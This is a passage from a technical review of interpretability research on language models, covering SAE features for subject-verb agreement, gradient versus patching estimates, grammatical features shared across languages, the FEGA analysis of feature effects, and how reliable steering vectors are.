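Using ratios keeps "is", "has" and "does" from dominating the total just because they are common. But the ratios are unreliable for very improbable verbs. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct form "shoot" 0.00005. The score therefore weights each pair by −1/ln(p), where p is the combined probability of its two forms. A pair with a probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.43, and a pair with 0.01% gets 0.11.

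Two further penalties shrink the score if an intervention changes how likely the model is to use a given verb in either form, or to use any of the verbs at all. They are meant to separate a change in number from general damage, but they can also make general damage look like a small change in number. Suppose the score is 2 after a singular noun and −2 after a plural one. A 20% penalty lowers the first score to 1.6, a tenth of the way to the plural score, even if the intervention leaves the model's preference between the two forms unchanged. Small effects on this measure are therefore hard to interpret.

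### Measuring the link from one feature to another

The interventions are patches between the two versions of a sentence. To test whether feature C affects a later feature E, the researchers run the plural sentence with C set to its value in the singular one. They then calculate how far E moves towards its own singular value:

singularizing strength = (E after the patch − E in the plural sentence) / (E in the singular sentence − E in the plural sentence)

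If E is 8 in the plural sentence, 0 in the singular one and 2 after the patch, the strength is (2 − 8)/(0 − 8) = 0.75. The *pluralizing strength* comes from the opposite patch, which gives C its plural value in the singular sentence. Replacing E with the verb score gives the strength of C's effect on the model's choice of verb form. Features and links counted as important if their strength was above 0.2 in at least one direction.

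The clearest chain runs from 0:mlp:134 on the noun to 5:attn:966 on the final token:

1. In "The dogs that the woman sees", 0:mlp:134 is highly active at "dogs". Pythia computes a layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token. The feature can therefore register that "dogs" is plural, but not that it is the subject.
2. Attention carries the information to "sees". One head in the last layer accounts for about 56% of the link between the two features.
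3. At "sees", 5:attn:966 becomes active. When the researchers gave 0:mlp:134 its singular value, 5:attn:966 moved 75% of the way to its own singular value on average across the rc set. The opposite patch had a smaller effect.
4. The model then favours plural verbs. Patching 0:mlp:134 changed the verb score strongly in both directions, and again lowering the feature in plural sentences did more than raising it in singular ones.

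In all four sets, a plural noun affects the verb mainly by suppressing wu:3016, a direction shared by singular verbs in the unembedding. The tokens that wu:3016 promotes most include "is", "includes" and "involves", which shows that it belongs with singular verbs, although one passage of Solinsky and Pakhomov's paper lists it among the plural noun features. In these sentences the model tends to predict a singular verb unless something suppresses that direction. Promoting plural verbs matters less. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe 5:attn:966 as the most prominent "say a plural verb" feature.

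Each strength measures a single link, so one can't tell from a strong effect of 0:mlp:134 on the verb how much of it passes through 5:attn:966. The noun feature could also act through other features. To find out, one would patch the noun feature while holding 5:attn:966 at its original value, then measure how much of the effect on the verb remains. Solinsky and Pakhomov used this kind of test to remove unnecessary links between features. 5:attn:993 complicates the analysis because it was active together with 5:attn:966 in all contexts and also promotes plural verbs. Similarly, 0:mlp:829 has almost the same downstream effects as 0:mlp:134. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAEs split single features in two.

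### How the right noun is chosen

Since 0:mlp:134 doesn't distinguish subjects from other nouns, attention has to select the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature for "subject" in the queries and keys of the head that connects the noun to the final token. They ablated each of the 1,024 features in the SAE for that head's queries. In 11.0% of cases, this cut the link from 0:mlp:134 to 5:attn:966 by more than half. But removing random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases, so the SAE's features explained the head's attention no better than random directions did. The main gap in this account is that it doesn't explain how the model identifies the subject.

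They had more success with the information the heads copy, which is contained in the heads' *value* vectors. In the rc set, a single feature in one head's value vectors accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the important links.

In sentences with a phrase or clause between subject and verb, information from the subject also takes a second route. It first affects features at the next token, such as "that" or "in", instead of going straight to the final token. One of these features, 2:attn:1119, is high after singular nouns, and another, 2:attn:4007, is high after plural ones. At later positions, 2:attn:1119 suppresses 4:attn:429, a feature that promotes plural verbs, while 2:attn:4007 increases it. A plural noun therefore promotes plural verbs partly by suppressing 2:attn:1119, which would otherwise suppress 4:attn:429. A ranking of the features usually active with 2:attn:1119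 would tend to miss its link to 4:attn:429, for the same reason that TWERA handles inhibition badly.

The second route also explains some of the model's difficulty with sentences that begin "The boys that the mother". The next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular, but "boys" activates 4:attn:429 on every token of the clause after it, so the feature pushes towards a plural verb too early. When the researchers removed the feature from the final token, the model's preference for singular verbs rose.

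### A feature that can change the verb but doesn't carry agreement

Feature 4:mlp:961 shows why a successful intervention is not enough. Setting it on the final token of the rc sentences strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. The effect held across many verb pairs and sentences, so one odd verb or sentence could not explain it.

Without any intervention, the activations of 4:mlp:961 followed the number of "dogs" in "The man that the dogs see", although the next verb has to agree with "man". The feature therefore can't be what carries the number of "man" across the clause, even though the model responds to it as if it did. It is a real counterpart of feature C in the toy model, which could make the model output "are" but didn't do so on ordinary text.

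Unlike feature C, 4:mlp:961 may still contribute to agreement. The circuit for within_rc, where the verb agrees with the nearer noun, includes features from the same MLP layer that are absent from the circuits for the other sets. A feature that tracks the nearer noun would plausibly be found in that layer. An experimenter who only steered 4:mlp:961 would correctly conclude that it promotes plural verbs but would be wrong about the kind of sentence in which it matters.

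Solinsky and Pakhomov responded by requiring a candidate feature's natural activations to fall into two separate ranges, one for sentences where it should act and one for sentences where it shouldn't. Patching between paired sentences provides a similar safeguard. If a feature has the same activation whether the subject is "man" or "men", the patch changes nothing, so the test doesn't count an effect that the feature has only at values the experimenter picked.

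The opposite mistake is also possible. The plural noun features in the embedding differ in which nouns activate them most:

| Feature | Some of its top tokens | Singularizing strength on the verb, rc |
|---|---|---|
| we:108 | companies, citizens, people, farmers | 0.53 |
| we:1173 | pumps, mirrors, boxes, switches | 0.53 |
| we:365 | poems, saints, painters, songs | 0.55 |

Someone working from this list might well label we:108 "groups of people and organisations" and we:365 "art and religion". These labels would describe the examples fairly, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the features affect whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

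### Where gradients miss effective features

Gradients predicted the sign of most ablation effects in the work by Guo and colleagues, but the agreement studies show that a gradient-based search can miss features with large effects.

Solinsky and Pakhomov searched for features on the noun that would flip the verb's number, taking the 60 candidates with the strongest gradients. This produced three features from the first MLP on nounpp and rc (0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829), but only 0:mlp:134 on within_rc. Yet the other two had strong effects when patched in the within_rc sentences. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, gradients missed important embedding features, again mostly in within_rc, so the researchers had to patch all 16,384 features of one embedding SAE and all 32,768 of the other. They suspect that gradients shrink on the way back to the earliest layers.

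The neuron that computes max(0, z − 3) made a gradient overestimate the effect of an ablation, and it can also make a gradient miss an effect. If z is 2 in a singular sentence, the slope is 0, so the gradient predicts that a patch raising z to 5 will change nothing, but the patch raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2.

Marks and colleagues compared gradient estimates with full patches on 30 inputs from their own set of relative clauses. The estimates were generally good but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the noun features are. To improve them, they used *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at ten points between the old value and the new one. In the example, seven of the ten points lie above 3, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2. Integrated gradients was much more accurate in the early layers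 but required more computation. *RelP* (2025) repeated the agreement experiments with relevance patching, and in some settings its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found with integrated gradients.

A low gradient is a poor reason to discard a feature, especially one in an early layer. Discarding features on that basis could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a model has no feature of a certain kind.

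### Is the singular only the absence of the plural?

Linguists call a grammatical contrast *privative* if one value has a mark and the other is the lack of that mark, and *binary* if both values are marked. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that these models represent number privatively, with plural as the marked value.

Almost all the features that affected agreement from the noun's position activated strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones. In Pythia-70M, only long_rc revealed singular noun features. Patching a plural feature to a lower value in a plural sentence usually changed the verb more than patching it to a higher value in a singular one.

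To see whether this holds in larger models, they trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the effect of each model's strongest embedding feature on the verb score.

| Model and feature | Set | Singularizing strength | Pluralizing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | rc | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | nounpp | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | within_rc | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | rc | 0.56 | 0.26 |
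| | nounpp | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | within_rc | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | rc | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | nounpp | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | within_rc | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The preference for plural features replicated well. Every important embedding feature in all three models was high on plurals, except for one singular feature in Llama, we:5548. Because the researchers patched every embedding feature individually, a faulty gradient search can't explain the shortage of singular ones. But the second asymmetry did not replicate in Llama, where adding the main plural feature to a singular noun worked better than removing it from a plural one.

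Llama's result is consistent with privative number, the view that a singular noun is just a noun without the plural mark. If that view is right, adding the mark should be enough to make a singular noun behave like a plural, so both patches should work about equally well. Llama's we:440 comes closest to this in within_rc. The small effect of adding a plural feature in Pythia and Gemma needs an explanation.

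A threshold in a later layer could produce the imbalance even if the model marked singular and plural equally strongly. Suppose three units are each +1 on plural nouns and −1 on singular ones, and a later neuron computes max(0, sum − 1). After a plural noun, the sum is 3 and the output is 2. Giving one unit its singular value lowers the sum to 1 and the output to 0, for a singularizing strength of 1. After a singular noun, the sum is −3 and the output is 0. Giving one unit its plural value raises the sum to −1, but the output stays at 0, so the pluralizing strength is 0.

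Pythia has eight important plural features in the rc set. Their singularizing strengths add up to 3.6, while their pluralizing strengths add up to just 0.79. If the features made separate, additive contributions, the singularizing total could exceed 1 only if other features pushed the opposite way. More likely, the plural verb depends on several features at once, so removing any one of them has, on average, nearly half the full effect. The uneven patching results are therefore evidence about how later layers combine the features, but only weak evidence about whether the singular has its own mark.

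The scarcity of singular features is better evidence, but it could come from the SAE. Suppose one value in the stream is +1 on plural nouns and −1 on singular ones. An SAE can represent this with a general noun feature that writes −1 and a plural feature that writes +2, so singular nouns need no further feature. It could instead use a noun feature that writes +1 and a singular feature that writes −2. If singular nouns are more common in the training data, the first solution uses fewer active features, so an SAE trained for sparsity would tend to find it. It would then have a plural feature and no singular one, even though the model marks both.

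One could test whether number is privative or binary by measuring where words lie along the plural direction, without using the SAE's activations. If number is privative, singular nouns should lie in about the same place as words that have no number, such as "quickly". If it is binary, singular and plural nouns should lie on opposite sides of those words.

English may also contribute to the asymmetry. A plural noun usually has a suffix, and a word in that form is nearly always plural, while a form like "park" can be a singular noun, a verb or part of "park bench". Solinsky and Pakhomov note that linguists have long treated the plural as the marked number, and they think the asymmetry probably comes from the models' training text.

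The privative description also fits only part of the circuit. One token after the noun, the feature 2:attn:1119 activates strongly for singular subjects and competes with a plural counterpart, so both numbers have a feature there. Evidence from three quite different models suggests that SAEs mostly mark the plural on the noun itself. We don't yet know whether the models themselves represent the singular as the absence of plural marking.

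Solinsky and Pakhomov also found fewer important number features in the larger models (between one and three in each set, compared with seven or eight in Pythia) and take this as a sign that their method will scale. This seems premature, since the three models differ in much more than size and they had to abandon their gradient filter to get the result.

### Agreement circuits from an earlier study

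Marks and colleagues had worked on the same problem from the other direction. Instead of following individual links, they looked for a set of features that could produce agreement in Pythia-70M when everything else was ablated. They measured a circuit's *faithfulness* as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb form, and "nothing" means every feature is set to its average value. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full model's preference. Fewer than 100 SAE units reproduced most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half. The measurement starts at the third layer because the earliest features respond to specific words and would not carry over to new sentences.

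Marks and colleagues count the SAE's reconstruction error at each point as a unit, so some of those 100 units are errors rather than features. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model, so part of the circuit is information that the SAEs didn't capture and nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues also drew a smaller circuit, for agreement across a relative clause, that people could label by hand. It has 86 units and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the labelled algorithm accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

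Within that limit, the two studies agree well. Marks and colleagues also found two routes. One runs from features for the noun's number to features that promote the matching verb form. The other uses features that detect the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause at the token after the subject. The circuits for sentences with prepositional phrases and those with relative clauses shared more than 85% of their features. Both studies used the same model and many of the same sentences, but they trained different SAEs and scored the verbs differently, so the two routes are unlikely to be an artifact of one SAE. Other models may handle agreement differently.

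Marks and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable the features were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.3, random features 52.8 and neurons from the neuron circuit 30.2. The raters often mistakenly named the topic of the examples, such as "text about politics", when the examples shared a grammatical property, such as plural nouns. They had also seen the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was ablated, so grammatical features are apparently easy to mislabel even with some evidence of their effects.

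### Grammatical features shared across languages

If a feature represents plurality rather than a list of English words, it might also work in other languages. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a hint of this in Pythia-70M, where wu:2871 is the main plural verb direction in the unembedding. The tokens it promotes most include French "sont" ("are"), Portuguese "são" ("are") and Italian "hanno" ("have"). Solinsky and Pakhomov did not test the feature on sentences in those languages.

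In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from a middle layer's activations. They then used integrated gradients to find the 32 SAE features with the greatest effect on each classifier.

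For the same concept, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. In Llama-3-8B, ablating every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The researchers conclude that the classifiers rely mainly on a small set of features shared by many languages.

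These effects are on classifiers that the researchers trained and the language model never uses. A feature could be essential for a classifier to recognise the plural in French and still have no influence on the verb form the model predicts, just as the adjective features of Menon and colleagues tracked adjectives without affecting the next word. The SAEs may also make the overlap look larger than it is. They were trained mostly on English text, so they may contain few features specific to Turkish or Hebrew grammar, even if the models have separate directions for it.

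Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the model's own output. They clamped features for number, gender and tense while the model translated, using English, French, German and Turkish, and report that this changed the translations precisely. This experiment is much more relevant, but the clamped values could lie well outside the natural range, so patching between natural singular and plural sentences would be a better test.

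Features can also serve more than one grammatical concept. The sets of multilingual features for two different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%. This higher overlap is expected, because many languages express number and gender with a single ending or pronoun. An intervention meant to change only number might therefore also change gender.

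### Features for sentences with two possible structures

Agreement has a simple rule and one correct answer. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied a harder case, in which the grammar allows two continuations. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if "the bill" is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" is the subject of the next clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was law". Linguists call sentences like this *garden-path* sentences because readers tend to assume the first structure and stumble if it turns out to be wrong.

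Pythia-70M also gives the comma the higher probability here. After sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", it gives "was" a higher probability than a full stop, although "was" continues the reading that people find less natural. Hanna and Mueller measured each preference as the difference between the two probabilities and used integrated gradients to find the features with the greatest effect on it. They labelled these features by hand because they found language models to be poor at labelling syntactic features.

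Many features in the early layers detect a single word. One responds only to "the", which is equally compatible with both structures, yet the feature still affects the model's choice. Later features depend more on grammar. In the residual stream after layer 4, feature 14907 responds to words that could end a subordinate clause, and feature 8505 responds to objects and to nouns in prepositional phrases. For these later features, the direction of the effect matches the label, with object features favouring the comma and subject features favouring "was".

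To confirm this, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 2.0 at the final noun and the object features to zero in sentences like the one about the politician. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun back to the verb. After these changes, "was" became more likely than the full stop. The reverse changes made the full stop more likely than "was" in sentences like the one about the guitarist, while changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case. The effects of these groups follow the structure of the sentence, as number features follow the noun. But on the unaltered sentences, the average activation of the features for each reading was only between 0.27 and 0.41. Although this average includes inactive features, a value of 2.0 may give them a stronger effect than they usually have.

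The circuits are also incomplete. For the guitarist type, 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20. For the politician type, 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning the circuit alone has a much stronger preference than the full model, so some of the missing features must weaken that preference. Hanna and Mueller say that a faithfulness close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M.

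Without interventions, more than half of the features for each reading were active in the ambiguous sentences. The model therefore represents both structures at once, and its preference depends on the balance between them. A label such as "object noun" for feature 8505 would be misleading if it implied that the model represented the noun only as an object.

Hanna and Mueller then asked whether the same features help a model answer questions about the finished sentence. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" should be no. Pythia-70M gave the same answer regardless of the question, so they used Gemma-2-2B, which answered 71 to 83% of such questions correctly. They used the same method to find the syntactic features that determined how Gemma would continue a sentence, then altered those features while it answered questions. Its accuracy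 hardly changed. The features that mattered most for the answers had almost no overlap with the syntactic ones, and many simply promoted "Yes" or "No". Some of those promoting "Yes" activate on phrases such as "Of course".

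## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A feature writes in the same direction whenever it is active, but its effect on the output can differ between prompts. For example, the syntactic features that determine how Gemma-2-2B continues a sentence hardly change its answers to questions about that sentence. A single description of what a feature promotes leaves out these differences.

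### How a fixed direction leads to different outputs

A feature's effect on the logits can vary with context because its output passes through later layers, whose response depends on the rest of the text. If the unembedding came directly after the SAE, the effect would always be a multiple of the feature's decoder–unembedding projection.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect of adding a vector v to the model's activations, at strength α, as

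change in logits ≈ α I(x) v

Here I(x) is a matrix that describes how the logits on prompt x respond to small changes at the steered layer. The vector v is fixed, but I(x) depends on where the attention heads attend, which later neurons are active and the norm of the residual stream vector on that prompt. The approximation works only for small changes.

Suppose a feature makes an attention head copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and this adds 2 to the copied word's logit. If the word is "apple", ablating the feature changes the logits of "apple" and "car" by (−2, 0). If the word is "car", the change is (0, −2). The feature causes copying in both cases, but the two logit changes are perpendicular.

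### Measuring the shape of a feature's effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measure this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* using *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis* (FEGA). They ablate one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record how all the logits change relative to the unedited SAE reconstruction. Each context gives a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and together these vectors form the feature's *effect cloud*.

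FEGA divides each vector by its length, so that weak effects count as much as strong ones, and then calculates the average similarity between pairs:

C = [sum of v_i · v_k over all i ≠ k] / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of contexts and v_i is the normalized effect in context i. The following example uses three contexts and only two tokens:

| Context | Change in the logits of "apple" and "car" | Length | Normalized effect |
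|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, −3) | 5 | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) |

The dot product is 0.8 for contexts 1 and 2, 0 for contexts 1 and 3, and 0.6 for contexts 2 and 3. The sum in the formula counts each pair twice, so C = 2(0.8 + 0 + 0.6)/(3 × 2), or about 0.47. A feature must have a C of at least 0.80 for FEGA to classify it as having one consistent direction, which Hoang and colleagues call a *directed ray*. If the third effect had been (−4.8, −1.4), the dot products would have been 0.8, 0.96 and 0.94, and C would have been 0.90.

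A low C can have several causes, so FEGA also tests for other shapes:

- The effects lie along one line but point in opposite directions in different contexts. The feature might raise a set of tokens on some prompts and lower the same set on others.
- The effects fall into a few groups, each with its own consistent direction.
- A small number of directions, between two and eight, accounts for at least 90% of the variation in the normalized effects.
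- The effects share an average direction, and their deviations from it follow only a few directions.
- The effects are *diffuse*, spreading over many directions with no simpler pattern.

FEGA tests the more specific shapes first and assigns the first one that fits. It assigns no shape to a feature with fewer than eight measurable effects. If a feature has enough effects but meets none of the criteria, including those for a diffuse cloud, FEGA labels its geometry *undefined*.

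### Value-like and pointer-like features

In programming, a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of data stored elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues borrow these terms to distinguish roles a feature can have. A *value-like* feature is tied to stable information, such as the country a city belongs to. One might expect a feature for Paris to have similar effects whether the prompt is about capitals or tourism. A *pointer-like* feature, such as the copying feature in the example above, supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies.

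*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model uses pointers to retrieve information. The model copies the same reference to an earlier token, where it also stores some information, and to a later token, where it may use that information. An attention head at the later token matches the two copies and retrieves the information. The matching can work the same way in every text even though the retrieved information differs.

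To find features of both kinds, Hoang and colleagues used five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a random series of words and copy the word that came after it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Apply a label defined in the prompt, such as "find" for text containing both "produce" and "smell" | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Complete an invented rule from the prompt, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
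| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing a few examples, such as "apple" into "Apfel" | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Value-like |

They studied three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of the first four tasks, they collected 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. These came from 1,000 families of prompts that share a template, examples or rules. They selected a feature if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. This gave 4 to 78 features for each task and SAE, or 239 selections in total. Some features were selected for several tasks and are counted more than once. The total also includes the features for translation, which is partly value-like.

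The value-like features were found through interventions. RAVEL tests whether replacing some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. A training procedure searched for the smallest set of features that could do this. It selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE. None of these features was selected for any of the other four tasks.

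### Ablating pointer-like features as a group

The rule for choosing pointer-like features is correlational, so the chosen features might be active on every prompt without helping the model answer. Hoang and colleagues therefore ablated all the features selected for a task together, at the last token. They compared the result with 20 other ablations, each removing the same number of different features that were active about as often and as strongly. They used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. The table gives six of the twelve results.

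| SAE | Task | Features ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| ReLU | PrOntoQA | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| TopK | Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka | PrOntoQA | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |

In all twelve cases, removing the selected features did more damage than removing the matched ones. The model clearly depends on most of these groups, though removing the copying group in the ReLU SAE made little difference. However, the experiment doesn't show that every feature in a group matters, or that the features perform the operation the task was designed to test. In the TopK SAE, the copying and Word Content groups share four of their ten distinct features. The shared features may support in-context tasks in general,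 or something simpler, such as recognising that an answer comes next. Ablating them on prompts with a similar layout but no copying would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Few features have one consistent direction

FEGA then classified the effects of each feature separately. The percentages below are shares of the features with enough measurable effects.

| | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
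|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough effects | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional structure | 3 (1.3%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Opposite directions or several groups | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that pointer-like features mostly have diffuse effects, while value-like features have more structured effects that usually span several directions. They suggest that removing a feature for France might raise another country's logit on one prompt and affect words for languages on a different prompt.

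The best-supported part of this result is that features rarely have one consistent direction. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like selections did. The 239 include selections with undefined geometry, which did not qualify as having one consistent direction but have not been shown to be diffuse either, so the word "diffuse" applies to only 74. Among value-like features, 25 of 10,632 (0.2%) had one consistent direction, compared with 1.3% of the pointer-like selections, but three pointer-like cases are too few to support a comparison.

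The claim that value-like features are more structured is weaker, because the number of contexts affects the classification. Any eight vectors fit within eight dimensions, so if a feature has only eight measurable effects, all perpendicular to one another, FEGA's published thresholds classify them as low-dimensional even though no two are alike. A set of 64 perpendicular effects would not meet those thresholds. Pointer-like features are active on at least 90% of 50,000 prompts, so they should easily have 64 contexts. Value-like features are often much rarer, and between 40% and 59% of those selected, depending on the SAE, had too few measurable effects to be classified. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how many contexts each feature had. Researchers could check this by reclassifying pointer-like features using only as many contexts as the value-like features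 have.

The selection rules also make a difference likely before any effects are measured. A feature that is active on nearly every copying prompt can't contribute by always promoting the same answer, because the answer changes from prompt to prompt. A value-like feature, however, could be active mainly on French cities, for which the answer is always "France". The label "value-like" is also doubtful for many features. The set from the ReLU SAE contains about a fifth of that SAE's features, and it seems unlikely that so many are specifically about countries.

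### The choice of measurement

C compares changes across the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the model would never produce in that context. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 3, but also moves 200,000 irrelevant tokens by 0.02 each, up or down in a pattern that differs from prompt to prompt. The irrelevant changes have a combined length of 0.02 × √200,000, or about 8.9. The similarity between two prompts would then be about

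3² / (3² + 8.9²) = 0.10

FEGA would find no consistent direction, even though the only change that matters for the output is the same every time. Adding the same amount to every logit also affects C without changing any probability. Weighting each token by its probability would bring the measure closer to what the model writes.

The layer also matters. Layer 12 is about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, so many later layers can still alter a feature's effect. After the last layer, only normalization and the unembedding remain, so a feature's effect should stay much closer to its fixed projection. Arad and colleagues found that features that promote their own top tokens are concentrated in the last third of this model. Consistent directions may therefore be common in late layers and rare at layer 12. Hoang and colleagues studied only layer 12 of this model, and they say the results may differ at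 other layers and in larger models.

### A consistent effect on later features

A pointer-like feature could affect the logits differently in different contexts and still have the same effect on the next layers. The copying feature, for example, might always activate the same later features, which then make an attention head retrieve a different word depending on the prompt. FEGA can't detect this because it measures only the logits. Hoang and colleagues propose applying it at successive layers, which would show where a consistent effect starts to vary between contexts. No one has yet tested whether the features they studied work this way.

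Experiments on other models suggest this is plausible. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit (a 0 or a 1) that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they changed the model's internal representation of the bit but left the text alone. If the model uses the changed bit, it should apply the next move to that bit instead of the one in the text.

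In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit changes the state that the model computes from, and this role predicts the answer in each case. A list of promoted tokens would make the edit look inconsistent, since it favours 0 after one move and 1 after another. However, the models were specially trained for the task, and the edit covered up to 16 directions found from labelled examples, not an SAE feature.

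In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found SAE features in Gemma-1 2B that are closer to the pointer-like features of FEGA. They studied prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small". One feature for antonyms, which they call a *task-execution feature*, is most active just before the second word of a pair, such as on "and" in "hot and cold". When they steered with such features on prompts without examples, the model got better at the matching task, and most features helped with only one task or a few similar ones. Like Kamath and colleagues' "opposite" features, the antonym feature supports a different answer for each word, so its effects on the logits must vary.

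Kharlapenko and colleagues also found *task-detection features*, which are active earlier in the prompt, where an example completes the task. Disabling their directions disabled the task-execution features, and the connection runs through attention and MLP layers. This is the closest evidence that a feature can affect later features reliably while the answer varies. But they combined the effects over many tokens and prompts, so their results don't show how much the effect varies between prompts. To measure that, one could ablate a task-detection feature in many contexts, record the changes in later features instead of logits, and calculate C from those changes.

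In discussing what FEGA implies for steering, Hoang and colleagues suggest that a fixed direction may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying. That may be true of the features they selected, but the antonym feature also writes a fixed direction, and adding it improved answers whose tokens have nothing in common. Whether steering is reliable depends on what one wants to control. A diffuse effect cloud is a bad sign if the goal is to promote a particular word, but a feature that correctly carries out an operation on many different words would have one too.

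Conversely, similar outputs can come from different internal effects. Shih and colleagues built a steering vector for their state-tracking task by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples under the first set of rules, not far below the 80% for their direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the squared length of what it added lay in the directions that the direct edit had changed. Later layers may have turned one kind of change into the other, or the two interventions may have produced the same answer through different computations. So even a consistent effect on the output doesn't establish what a direction does inside the model.

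### Steering that works on some prompts and backfires on others

Steering experiments show the same dependence on context in more ordinary uses. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. Each vector was the average activation with an answer that shows the behaviour minus the average with one that doesn't. They added the vector to the residual stream of Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured how much the gap between the two answers' logits changed.

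On average, the vectors shifted the model towards the intended behaviour, but on about a third of the questions they shifted it away. This share ranged from 3% for the most steerable behaviour to 50% for the least steerable. These figures include shifts of any size, so many of the shifts may not have changed the model's answer. The vectors were also built from labelled examples and are not SAE features, though an SAE feature's decoder row passes through the same later layers when it is added to the residual stream.

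Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that steering is unreliable when the model has no single coherent direction for a behaviour. Braun (2026) extends the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that the model often represents a behaviour non-linearly, in a way that one direction can't capture. The evidence for this is a correlation across datasets, which doesn't separate the effect of a poorly chosen direction from the effect of later layers that respond differently to the same direction on different prompts.

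*Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for steering varies from input to input, and proposes training a predictor to choose the layer for each one. If a feature seems to have no effect on some prompts, a similar direction at another layer might still work on them.

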